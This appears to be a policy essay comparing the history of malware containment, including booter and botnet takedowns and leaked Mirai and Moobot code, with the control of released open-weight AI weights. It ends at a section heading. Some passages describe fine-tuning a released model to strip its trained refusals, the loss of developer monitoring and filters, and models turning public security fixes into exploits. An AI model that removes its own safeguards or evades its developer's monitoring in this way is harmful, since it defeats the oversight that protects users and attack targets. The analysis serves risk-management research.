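# What the History of Containing Malware Predicts for Controlling Released AI Model Weights

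## Released weights, malware and the meaning of containment

The weights of an AI model are the numbers set during its training. A language model turns text into numbers, runs them through a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. The weights are the multipliers. Changing them changes how the model behaves, and anyone who copies them has the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Their models are called closed, or hosted. Other developers publish the weights for download, and these models are called open-weight. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, alter it and pass it on, and the developer cannot recall it.

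Governments and companies have tried for decades to contain other kinds of software. They have tried to shut down networks of hijacked computers, stop leaked attack code from spreading, limit the damage from exploits stolen from an intelligence agency, restrain sellers of commercial spyware, and keep criminals from getting the tools of professional security testers. That record is probably the best available evidence of what happens when someone tries to limit who holds, runs or misuses a file after its release. It does not apply directly to AI, because most people who download weights want them for ordinary purposes, unlike people who obtain a program that steals bank passwords. The files also differ in size, in what they need to run, and in how they go out of date.

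### From download to derivative

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released its model Kimi K3.1 Pro in two steps. On 23 October 2026 it opened the model to customers as a hosted service. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the full weights by 4 November, and they came out that day. During the twelve days in between, Moonshot could still have withheld them.

The weights are now on Hugging Face, the usual site for publishing open models. Moonshot AI's page there, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights) and lists the commands for running it. One command installs vLLM, a free program for running language models. Another downloads the weights and starts a server that other software can send questions to.

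The obstacle is the hardware needed to run the model. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on Kimi K3, its July model, which is the same size. According to the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the network contains 896 "experts", or sub-networks, and selects 16 of them for each fragment of text, so only 104 billion parameters are used at a time. This reduces computation but not storage, since the next fragment may need different experts.

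Quantization eases the storage problem by rounding each weight to fewer bits, which shrinks the model's file but reduces its accuracy somewhat. At 16 bits each, 2.8 trillion weights fill 5.6 terabytes; at 2.5 bits they would fill a little under 0.9. QuantTrio, an outside group, did roughly this to Moonshot's July model. Its version, *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, has the model's experts rounded to 2.5 bits and fits on one server with eight accelerator chips.

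Fine-tuning means continuing to train a model on new examples from where the developer stopped. Kimi K3.1 Pro was itself made by training Kimi K3 further, at a scale few others could afford, but smaller fine-tuning runs are cheap. People fine-tune a model to teach it a neglected language or a company's paperwork, and some do it to remove the model's trained refusals. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, describe how users fine-tune a released model, merge it with other models, compress it, wrap it in software that lets it act on its own, and upload the result for others to modify again. Each modified version is called a derivative. The developer ran its safety tests on the original model, and Toh and Jain argue that those tests reveal little about the derivatives.

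None of this makes the model "open source" in the older sense. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full training code, and nobody can rebuild the model from scratch without both. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the standard definition of open-source AI. Outsiders therefore could not reproduce a set of weights if it were lost, but a popular model's weights would be lost only if every one of its many copies vanished.

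### What the developer gives up

A developer's powers over a hosted model all come from controlling the machines that every request passes through. The developer can monitor use by scanning requests for accounts that seem to be preparing an attack. It can refuse service by banning those accounts, or by blocking a type of request with a filter outside the model. When somebody finds a way round the safeguards, it can update them for all users at once. It can also withdraw the model altogether. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes these options as permanently lost once the weights are released.

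In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the hosted model behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Four months later it published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare the two cases in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, and put downloads of gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face at over three million a month. If a comparable fault turned up in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version but could not make anyone switch to it.

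Toh and Jain specify that the loss of control applies to each copy separately. Moonshot can still ban a customer from the Kimi service it runs, but it cannot control a copy on somebody else's server. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes access as a spectrum, from models that never leave the company to models released with all their data and code, but draws one hard line where the weights become downloadable. Past that line, a developer still has its licence terms, though they may do little to prevent misuse. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that the models served Chinese military purposes.

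The property that makes it impossible to recall released weights also has benefits. A hospital that builds its record-keeping on a downloaded model can keep patient data in the building, and no developer can alter or retire the model. AISI lists both points among the benefits of open weights.

### Malware, exploits, botnets and patches

Malware is software written to harm, spy on or take over computers. Ransomware scrambles a victim's files and demands payment for the key; spyware reports what a phone's owner says, types and photographs. Programmers write malware in source code, which another program translates into a form that a computer can run. When malware leaks, anyone who gets the finished program can run it, but changing it is laborious without the source code. With the source code, they can change whatever they like and produce a new variant in an afternoon.

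An exploit is code that uses a specific flaw in other software. Nearly all software contains mistakes, and a few of them let an outsider do something the maker never intended, such as run their own program on a stranger's laptop. If the maker does not yet know of the flaw, the exploit is called a zero-day. An exploit typically works only against particular versions of one product. Attackers often use an exploit only to gain access, then install malware to carry out the rest of the attack.

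A botnet is a network of infected machines that one operator directs, usually without the owners' knowledge. Each machine contacts a command-and-control server, from which the operator issues orders, and then sends spam, harvests passwords or helps flood a website with traffic until it goes down. Some botnets have no central server and instead pass orders from one infected machine to the next.

A patch is a software update that removes a flaw and so disables exploits for it on the machines that install the update. Updates take time to arrive, and some machines never get them. A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. To test how much this now helps attackers, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published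 but not yet shipped to users. The model produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 of computing per exploit. Each exploit could read a visitor's files as soon as a web page loaded.

Some attack software is made for legitimate use. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks and report how they did it. The testers use tools that bundle exploits, remote control and password theft into one package, and anyone else who obtains the package can use it.

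### Four aims

People use "containment" to describe attempts to limit who holds, runs or misuses software. Many arguments about whether containment works arise because people judge a measure by an aim it wasn't designed to achieve, so it helps to distinguish four aims.

Reducing copies means fewer people have the file, and the obvious method is to delete it from hosting sites. Reducing use means fewer people run it, or they run it less, however many copies exist. Seizing a botnet's server, for example, reduces use but leaves the malware on the infected machines. Reducing harm means the people who run the file can do less damage with it, because someone has fixed the flaw they exploit or strengthened the target. Gaining time means delaying the copies, the use or the harm, which helps if someone acts in the meantime.

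If all six Firefox exploits had leaked onto the open internet, Mozilla's update would have failed completely as an attempt to reduce copies, because anyone could still download them. But it would have succeeded in preventing harm, except to users who had yet to install it, because the exploits don't work on updated browsers.

A containment measure can also achieve one aim while failing at another. A licence condition that only law-abiding users obey will reduce use but leave harm about the same. Removing a model from its hosting site cannot undo the release, but it does slow the spread, as AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes. Removal therefore succeeds as a way to gain time, but not as a way to eliminate the copies.

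Holding a model back can also give defenders time, although this is strictly a decision made before release and so not containment in any of the three senses. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to build complete exploits unaided, and limited it to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before comparable models reached attackers. GLM-5.3, which can also build complete exploits on its own, came out in August. Fasano and colleagues write for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and has an interest in this version of events. Finding a vulnerability is also not the same as fixing it. Still, for a few months defenders had a capability that the general public lacked.

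The table sets out the properties of five kinds of software on which these aims depend. Entries describe the typical case.

| Property | Botnets | Leaked source code | Exploits | Published attack tools | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need for a central server | Usually yes; some pass orders between infected machines | None to copy or modify it; malware built from it may need one | None | None from the toolmaker; intruders usually run their own control server | None after download |
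| Loss of value through patches | Partial: patches block new infections but do not clean infected machines | Partial: any exploits in it go stale, the rest still works | High: fails on each machine that installs the patch | Partial: bundled exploits go stale, remote-control functions still work | None for the weights; patches elsewhere remove flaws a model could exploit |
| File size | Kilobytes to megabytes per infected machine | Usually kilobytes to megabytes | Usually kilobytes | Megabytes to hundreds of megabytes | Gigabytes to terabytes |
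| Hardware needed | An ordinary server, plus the victims' machines | An ordinary computer | An ordinary computer | An ordinary computer | One graphics card for small models; a server with several accelerators for the largest |
| Share of legitimate use | Almost none | Small: research and detection | Moderate: research and testing | Large: authorised testing | Large: general-purpose software |
| Visibility of use to outsiders | High: control traffic and attacks cross other people's networks | Low until someone deploys a variant | Low for a rarely used zero-day, higher with mass use | Moderate: default settings leave recognisable traces | Low on private hardware; a hosting company can observe its own customers |

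### Where open-weight models stand in late 2026

The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the best closed models by some months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the newest measurement, from 3 December. It takes an open model's score on a common capability index and finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, now leads the index with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

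A figure like this depends on when it is measured. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and its lag has grown by a day every day since, as any model's does until someone releases a better one. Kimi also had close competitors. When it launched in October, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) listed the models it had just overtaken on a related index, including Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's closed models.

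Averages over a longer period are slightly higher. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated in May that the leading open models had been an average of four months behind closed ones since January. Mozilla instead compared the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete, and found a lag of about 4.4 months.

The estimated gap between open and closed models depends more on the choice of test than on the choice of month. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks from the first half of 2026, put the gap at four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on tests whose questions are secret. One likely reason is that developers train, deliberately or not, on material resembling the public tests. If so, the three-month figure is near the bottom of the plausible range. All these comparisons also use closed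 models already available to the public, and Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

Separate tests measure the ability to attack computer systems, the capability closest to the malware record. AISI tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, on 70 short tasks in skills such as finding flaws and breaking cryptography. It performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. On a simulated company network, where a full intrusion takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. The institute had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025. No defenders were watching the network, so the result is better evidence of relative skill than of success against a guarded target. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's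 testing centre, CAISI, also found the model's cyber capabilities comparable to those of Opus 4.6, but its overall capabilities level with those of a closed model six months older.

GLM-5.3 then became the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts its score where closed models stood six to seven months earlier. The index is a different test from the British one, so comparing the two ranges does not establish that the gap has widened since July.

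Official decisions about closed models can last for a fair part of a gap this size. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the US administration was still debating in June 2026 how Anthropic should release two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. GLM-5.2 was already available for download at the time.

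## Seizing the servers: botnet and booter takedowns

Most botnets stop working once the operator loses the central server. Police forces and technology companies have exploited this weakness for well over a decade, and have exploited a similar one in booters, which are websites that rent out attacks that flood a target with traffic. A takedown is a coordinated seizure or shutdown of the servers, domains or accounts that a botnet or booter needs. Researchers can measure takedowns unusually well because botnets and flood attacks both leave traces on other people's networks.

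### How a takedown works

Investigators first have to find the servers, usually by running a captured copy of the malware on an isolated computer and recording the addresses it contacts. Some of those addresses belong only to relays, so investigators ask hosting companies for records and trace the connections back. Booters are easier to find because they advertise openly. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues report in *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) that before the largest operation against booters, police bought attacks from the sites to confirm that they sold what they advertised. Some of these researchers helped with the preparations, which included testing the sites every week and ranking them by size.

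The next step is a court order, often aimed at a domain name. Malware typically contains its server's name rather than its numerical address, so the operator can move the server without updating every infected machine. A registrar sells the name, and a registry keeps the record used to find the server's address. If a court orders a change to that record, every infected machine that looks up the name connects to a computer the police have chosen.

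That computer is called a sinkhole. It accepts the connections, sends no orders and logs where each one came from, so that internet providers can warn the machines' owners. The owners still have to remove the malware, and many never do. Vu and colleagues point to Conficker, one of the largest botnets ever, which was still on millions of machines years after investigators redirected its connections.

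Sometimes the authorities remove the malware themselves. Infected machines take commands from a server, so police who take over the server can order the malware to delete itself. They need a court's permission, since the computers belong to the victims. Authorities can also remove malware from hacked servers. *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks* (Phillips, 2026) reports that US authorities removed Gootloader from more than 100 such servers in November 2026 and seized its American domains. The authorities blame Gootloader for ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims.

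Larger operations also make arrests and target the criminals' money. In June 2026, Europol and national police forces acted against the malware services SocGholish, Amadey and StealC simultaneously. They froze servers and funds, cleaned websites the criminals had hacked, and recovered stolen passwords, according to *'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

### How operators respond

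The simplest response is to buy another domain, and some booter operators keep spares. Botnet authors can automate the job with a domain generation algorithm, which generates a fresh list of names from something like the date. The operator needs to register only one name on the list, while police have to block them all. *Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes this technique and a related one called fast flux, in which a domain's numerical address changes every few minutes.

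A peer-to-peer botnet has no central server, so each infected machine keeps a list of others to pass orders to. In September 2026, investigators disrupted Sality, a peer-to-peer botnet that had been active since 2003 (TechRadar, *A botnet running for 23 years with over 15,000 endpoints*). *International effort shuts down long-running Sality botnet* (Kitson, 2026) describes US agencies seizing the domains and working with analysts from the security company CrowdStrike to cut off the infected computers, since seizing the domains alone would not have been enough. *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades* (CircleID) reports that cleaning those computers had only begun.

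Operators also move to countries whose authorities won't cooperate. In December 2022, 43 of the 49 booter domains that the FBI seized had American registrars, compared with 9 of 13 in May 2023. The police left one booter out of the December operation because its domains and hosting were all outside the United States.

Kimwolf, a botnet made up mostly of hijacked Android television boxes, has gone furthest in removing anything a court could seize. The Chinese laboratory XLab counted at least three takedowns of its domains in December 2025, according to TechRadar's *A massive new DDoS botnet has already snared 1.8 million devices*. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, counts two in *Kimwolf v7*. The developers responded by putting the server's address in the Ethereum Name Service, a directory stored on a blockchain. Thousands of computers hold copies of that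 directory, so no registrar can change the entry, and CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* explains that there is no company to serve with a court order. If the directory fails, the malware connects to a server hidden behind Tor, a network that conceals where its servers are.

### Two waves against the booters

Using a booter takes hardly any technical skill, and a subscription costs a few dollars a month, or about $20 for unlimited attacks. Each attack usually lasts five to ten minutes, long enough to knock an opponent out of an online game or disrupt a school's online exam.

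On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, taking about half of all working booters offline. US authorities charged six people, and British police arrested an 18-year-old. A second wave on 5 May 2023 took 13 domains from 11 booters, nine of which had already lost domains in December. Vu and colleagues followed both waves. Visitors to the seized domains landed on a warning page hosted by the researchers, who logged 20.7 million requests by the end of July 2023. For earlier traffic and visits to the replacement sites, they used estimates from the web analytics company Similarweb. Those estimates closely tracked the researchers' own logs.

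Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 25 came back, with a median delay of 19 hours. All 11 booters in the second wave came back, with a median delay of 42 hours. Operators also became quicker at rebuilding. The median time from registering a new domain to having a working site was eight hours in December. In May, it was one hour for the nine booters that police hit twice.

Most customers did not follow the booters to their new sites. The sites that returned after December drew 80–90% fewer visitors than the originals, although three-quarters of them had changed only the ending of their domain name. Visits to the sites that returned after May dwindled almost to nothing. This may be partly because customers didn't know where to look. Three-quarters of the IP addresses that reached the warning page had connected to only one of the seized domains, and a popular directory of booters shut down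 soon after the first wave.

A drop in visitors to these sites does not necessarily mean fewer attacks, so Vu and colleagues also counted attacks, using four datasets that together cover July 2021 to June 2023. Two of them, Hopscotch and AmpPot, come from networks of decoys. Many booters forge a victim's address on small requests to badly configured machines, which send much larger replies to the victim. This method relies on UDP, an internet protocol with no built-in check on the sender's address. The decoys imitate the badly configured machines and record the intended victims. The third dataset consists of alerts from customers of Netscout, a network security company, and also covers attacks over TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic. For the fourth, the researchers visited 207 booters every Monday and recorded the attack totals that many of the sites display to attract customers.

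Attack numbers rise and fall with the school holidays, so simply comparing attacks before and after a takedown could mislead. The researchers instead estimated each week's attacks from the long-term trend, the month and the takedowns. They used a negative binomial regression, a standard model for counts that vary more than independent events would. The model uses a logarithmic scale, so if a takedown has the coefficient *b*, attacks ran at *e^b* times the level expected without it. For Hopscotch, *b* was −0.499 and *e*^−0.499 is about 0.61, so attacks were about 39% lower than expected. The table converts the other coefficients in the same way.

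| Dataset | Weekly attacks before the first wave | Weekly attacks after | Change estimated by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch (decoys) | 45,000 | 25,000 | −39% |
| AmpPot (decoys) | 80,000 | 40,000 | −43% |
| Netscout, UDP attacks only | 100,000 | 70,000 | −16% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million | 45 million | −13% |

Vu and colleagues summarise the fall as 20–40%, but their estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the fall in Hopscotch runs from 3% to 62%. Two of the four datasets also showed a significant drop at Christmas 2021, when no takedown took place, so the researchers treat their figure as an upper limit on the takedown's effect. Christmas probably doesn't account for all of the 2022 drop, because it appeared in all four datasets, and in Netscout's data it was significant only for UDP attacks, the kind most closely associated with booters.

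The effect lasted about six weeks at most. By February 2023 the number of attacks had recovered, and Hopscotch was recording more than before the seizures. The second wave of seizures had no significant effect in any dataset.

The operation reduced use of the seized booters for many months, but attacks recovered within weeks. Two large booters, which together claimed more than half of all self-reported attacks, survived both waves and kept growing at about their previous rate. Small new sites made up the shortfall.

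### The 2018 operation and the search adverts

An earlier operation seems to have worked for longer. In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 booter domains and announced three arrests. In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues applied the same kind of model to decoy data and found about 32% fewer attacks than expected for ten weeks. Vu and colleagues cite this paper for a recovery time of about six weeks, but Collier and colleagues report ten.

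The 2018 operation hit far fewer sites than the 2022 one, but they included two of the three largest, and the remaining one ended up with around 60% of the market. In 2022, the two largest sites survived. The share of the market that police remove may matter more than the number of domains they seize, although two operations are weak evidence for this.

The effect of a takedown also seems to depend on language. Attacks on American targets fell by 49% after the 2018 operation, while attacks on French targets hardly changed. Collier and colleagues suggest that French customers used separate, French-language booters and may not have heard about the operation.

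Two other measures in the same study worked well, though neither involved seizing servers. In October 2016 HackForums, a large hacking forum, closed the section where booters advertised, after its owner spoke by phone with an FBI agent. Attacks stayed about 30% below the expected level for 13 weeks. By comparison, attacks fell by 21% for three weeks after police took down Webstresser, then the largest booter, in April 2018. Attacks on the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, more than doubled, presumably in revenge.

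The other measure was an advertising campaign that Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) ran on Google from late December 2017 to June 2018. The adverts warned people in the UK who searched for booters that these attacks are illegal, and the campaign cost a few thousand pounds. Attacks had been growing in both Britain and the United States through 2017. During the campaign they grew faster in the United States but stopped growing in Britain, where growth resumed within a few months of the last advert.

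The British evidence comes from one country and not from a controlled experiment, and Vu and colleagues note that similar adverts elsewhere in Europe had mixed results. Still, it fits what researchers know about booter customers, many of whom believe the service is legal. Collier and colleagues infer that newcomers were driving the growth in attacks and that the adverts deterred them.

### Botnets after a takedown

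After a takedown, a booter's customers have to find its new website, but infected machines try every address the malware gives them. If police miss one working channel, the operator keeps the whole network.

Ife and colleagues studied three malware operations after takedowns in late 2015. Their data covered downloads by 12 million users of Symantec's security software, sampled one day a week for a year. Dridex, which stole banking passwords, became more active while police were redirecting its traffic. Its operators used servers in up to 35 countries and spread the malware through ordinary file-sharing services that defenders couldn't simply block. Dorkbot's network activity dropped sharply after a combined sinkhole and seizure, then recovered with no visible long-term effect. Its operators had already been moving between servers before the takedown, so even the brief drop may have had another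 cause.

Upatre, a program for installing other malware, fared worse. Its activity fell sharply in November 2015, after Russian police arrested people in Moscow who were behind Dyre, the banking malware that Upatre mainly delivered. In the following months, Upatre's operators moved from big email services to their own domains. The study can't prove that the arrests caused the fall. It measured only downloads, and the botnets that police target may differ from others in ways that affect their recovery.

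A broader 2015 study by Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues, reported by Ife and colleagues, gives some support to seizures. It modelled how much spam came from individual internet providers before and after a series of botnet takedowns. Most takedowns had little effect left after six weeks, but those that included a seizure worked best over the long term. A takedown in one region sometimes reduced spam elsewhere and sometimes increased it. Even so, individual botnets can carry on after a seizure, as Dorkbot did.

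Emotet began as banking malware and later delivered other criminals' malware. In January 2021, police from eight countries took over several hundred of its servers. German police then sent the infected machines an update that deleted it that April. Emotet returned in November, when machines infected with another botnet, TrickBot, started installing a new version. The police had emptied Emotet's network, but its operators had partners with a network of their own. Even so, the operation's effect lasted about ten months, far longer than that of any of the booter takedowns.

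The FBI used a similar method against Qakbot in August 2023. It identified more than 700,000 infected machines, redirected the botnet's traffic to its own servers, and sent infected machines an uninstaller. It also seized over $8 million in cryptocurrency, but announced no arrests. By December Microsoft had spotted new emails carrying Qakbot. US prosecutors charged the alleged leader in 2025 and said he and his associates had kept attacking companies by other means after losing the botnet.

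Lumma, a program that steals passwords, recovered faster. Its developers rented it out by subscription, so it had many customers eager for it to return. In May 2025 Microsoft used a US court order to take about 2,300 of Lumma's domains, and the Justice Department seized the login pages for Lumma's customers. By July the security company Trend Micro saw Lumma attacking about as many accounts as before. The developers had moved some of their hosting to Russian providers. That autumn somebody published personal details of Lumma's alleged core members, which hurt it more than the seizures had. Many customers left for rival products, including StealC, which Europol's operation hit the following June.

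On 19 March 2026, in an operation by the United States, Canada and Germany, authorities seized domains and servers used by four botnets. The botnets, Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, had together infected more than three million devices. Aisuru, from which Kimwolf had grown, had issued more than 200,000 attack commands, according to the computer-crime news site KrebsOnSecurity (2026). In May police arrested a Canadian man whom they accuse of running Kimwolf.

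It is hard to tell how far Kimwolf has recovered. The version built to survive takedowns was in use in August, but Unit 42 had found it on 3 February, six weeks before the seizure. It is therefore evidence that the developers adapted to the December takedowns, but not of how many devices they recovered after March. CyberScoop adds that someone else may have built it to exploit Kimwolf's name. The Russian company StormWall complained in June that the operation had brought Russia no relief from flood attacks, as CNews reported in *Ликвидация ботнетов Aisuru и Kimwolf не позволила улучшить ситуацию с DDoS-атаками* (2026). However, StormWall sells protection against such attacks, and other botnets could have launched them. Measuring Kimwolf's recovery would require a count of infected devices since March to compare with the 1.8 million that XLab estimated in December.

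Seizing one operator's servers leaves more devices for its rivals. In January the security firm Synthient published the weakness Kimwolf used to spread. This slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but several new botnets copied the method and began competing for the same devices, according to KrebsOnSecurity.

### Why GameOver Zeus stayed down

The takedown of GameOver Zeus is the strongest case of lasting success. The botnet infected between 500,000 and a million computers and, by the FBI's estimate, stole more than $100 million. Its peer-to-peer design had two layers of protection. Infected machines passed orders to one another through relays, and if they lost contact, they fell back on a domain generation algorithm that produced 1,000 domain names a week.

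In June 2014 investigators attacked all of GameOver Zeus's communication channels at once. They fed false entries into the infected machines' lists of peers until the machines connected only to computers the investigators controlled. Police seized relay servers, and court orders kept the operator from using the backup domains. The Justice Department also named and charged the alleged operator, Evgeniy Bogachev. CryptoLocker, the ransomware that GameOver Zeus had been delivering, stopped working too. About five weeks later criminals released a new version of GameOver Zeus without the peer-to-peer network, but it never approached the size of the original.

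The completeness of the takedown probably explains this result better than the number of servers seized, since police had taken several servers in other operations without achieving it. Bogachev had no way left to send the infected machines an update, whereas Kimwolf's developers lost some domains and still had time to redesign. He also lacked a friendly botnet ready to reinstall his malware at scale, which Emotet's operators had in TrickBot. Lumma's developers rented their malware to anyone who would pay, but the one group that owned GameOver Zeus did not, so it had no large base of paying customers waiting for a replacement.

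A single case cannot show which of these mattered most. Bogachev remained free in Russia, so arrest was not the reason. The crime also continued after the botnet ended, and the NCA later traced the leadership of the Dridex gang to people who had worked with Bogachev.

### What a takedown could reach in AI

Even a takedown as complete as that one would not affect a downloaded model. A court could end Moonshot's hosted Kimi service, but downloaded copies never contact Moonshot, so there would be no connections to redirect to a sinkhole and log. The copies also can't be deleted remotely. The FBI could delete Qakbot because the malware was built to accept commands over the internet, but a weights file has no such channel back to its developer.

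Some malware shares this property once it is separated from the people running it. Seizing servers can cut off one gang's botnet, but it cannot affect the published source code of Mirai, an earlier botnet program, or the pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, a penetration-testing tool, that intruders keep on their own disks.

Takedowns can reach businesses that sell access to models. Someone who wants a model without its refusals but lacks the hardware to run one can pay a website that does, much as a booter's customer pays for an attack. Police can target the site's domain and its means of taking payment. Resellers would be especially vulnerable. Some small booters don't run their own attack infrastructure and automatically pass their customers' orders to a larger booter. In the logs that Vu and colleagues kept, ten booters accounted for 97% of these automated orders. If a few suppliers likewise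 ran the models for many sites, closing one supplier could disable many of those sites.

The operator of such a site would still have the weights, however, and could reopen under another name after finding new machines to run them on. Past booter takedowns suggest that switching to a new name would take hours.

Police can also keep disrupting the parts of a crime that don't depend on the model. A gang that uses an open-weight model to write ransomware still has to deliver it and collect payment, and police can seize its servers as they would any other criminal's. Disrupting these steps can reduce the harm done with a model without reducing the number of people who have it.

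The researchers who measured the booter takedowns still think they are worth repeating. In *Taking Down Booters*, a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, the blog of Cambridge's computer security group, they argue that even short disruptions waste operators' time, confuse customers and make the trade feel less safe. A lull of a few weeks helps more at Christmas, when many teenagers are at home and attacks usually become more of a problem. The researchers think takedowns should aim to turn a cheap service for bored teenagers into a niche one for committed criminals.

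Their data offer some support. Over the two months after the first wave, messages on the seized booters' Telegram channels fell from about 1,000 a week to 300. One operator told customers that earning money this way had become too risky, and another put the site's source code up for sale. The NCA had also set up fake booters, which let people register and then showed them a warning. These sites received only about 7,000 visits, nearly all in a short burst, but afterwards customers of real booters could no longer be sure who was running them. On HackForums, the old belief that booters are legal had largely faded.

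This pressure works on people who depend on a seller. Booter customers were mostly beginners, and only about 2% of visits to the seized sites came through a public proxy or similar service that hides the visitor's address. Losing a subscription, or fearing that the police run the site, could also deter a beginner who pays for access to a model with its safeguards removed. But that customer, unlike the booter customer, can download a small open-weight model and run it on a single graphics card, which leaves no supplier for the police to shut down.

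## Leaked source code and modified models

Published source code, which server seizures cannot affect, is probably the closest thing to published weights in the malware record.

### Mirai outlives its authors' botnet

Mirai infects cheap connected devices such as home routers, security cameras and video recorders. The original version scanned the internet for devices that accepted remote logins and tried passwords from a list of 62 combinations, many of them factory settings that owners had never changed. According to Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* (2026), two of its three creators ran a company that sold protection from flood attacks for Minecraft servers and launched such attacks itself to win customers.

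On 30 September 2016, when the botnet had between 200,000 and 300,000 devices, one of Mirai's three creators posted its source code on HackForums. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet 'Evooo1Bot' Turns Victims Into Proxies* attributes the leak to self-protection, since investigators were closing in and the code would no longer point to its creators if many people ran it. The plan failed, and all three later pleaded guilty and agreed to help the FBI.

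The most detailed measurements of what followed are in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017). The researchers collected about 1,000 samples of the malware and traced the control servers named in them. Grouping the servers by shared domains or addresses gave 33 separate groups. The researchers could not prove that each group had a different operator, but some of the botnets attacked one another's servers, so there were certainly several operators.

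The original botnet lost its lead by mid-October. On 21 October, three weeks after the release, one of the newcomers attacked Dyn, a company that handled domain name lookups for many large websites, and users had trouble reaching Amazon, Netflix and Twitter. Judging by traffic at one large American internet provider, this newcomer became the biggest of the 33 groups. Its malware samples show no sign of further development. Another group kept adding passwords to its version but ranked only 19th.

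Infections peaked at 600,000 in late November, after somebody added an exploit for a type of home router, and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017. Deutsche Telekom patched its customers' routers soon after the new version attacked them. Much of the rest of the decline happened on a few networks. The number of infected devices on Telefónica Colombia's network fell by 98.5%, which suggests that the company intervened. Defenders thus greatly reduced the use of Mirai within months, even though nobody could reduce the number of copies of its source code.

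Mirai's code is still in use ten years later. Censys reports that Cloudflare, which protects websites from flood attacks, ranked Mirai traffic third among network-level attack types in early 2025. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* (2026) lists 254 Mirai control servers for the first half of 2026, down from 380 in the previous six months. It lists another 594 for Aisuru, a Mirai descendant. Aisuru's offshoot Kimwolf has split into more than 20 competing botnets since the March takedown.

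### Moobot

Moobot is a Mirai derivative that researchers first found in 2019. Criminals installed it on Ubiquiti routers that still had the default administrator password. Hackers from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, then used Moobot to add their own scripts and turned the routers into an espionage network.

After obtaining a court's permission in January 2024, the FBI used Moobot itself to copy and delete stolen data and malicious files from the routers, then changed their firewall settings to block remote management. An FBI official put the number of routers at over a thousand, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's February announcement, *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of Botnet* (2024). The owners could undo the firewall change, and a router reset to its factory settings would be open to infection again unless its owner chose a new password.

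Moobot turned up again on 30 July 2026, on a misconfigured server whose files anyone could read. Censys' *Open Directory Exposes Moobot Source Code and Ongoing Activity* (2026) reports that the server held the source code and a tutorial in Chinese on how to build it. The tutorial suggests that several people may be sharing the code. The code also contained a previously undocumented, inactive function for downloading and running other programs. Censys thinks this function is the most plausible way the GRU put its own tools on the routers.

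A control server in Amsterdam linked to the same operation was active that August. It issued more than 500 orders for short attacks on various targets, much as a booter would. Censys believes the operator wants money and has no connection to a state.

This evidence doesn't show that the 2024 operation failed. The operation aimed to remove the GRU from a particular set of routers, and there is no sign that the 2026 botnet includes them. But anyone with the source code could build the same program and look for other devices, and somebody was running it two and a half years later.

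### Babuk, Conti and LockBit

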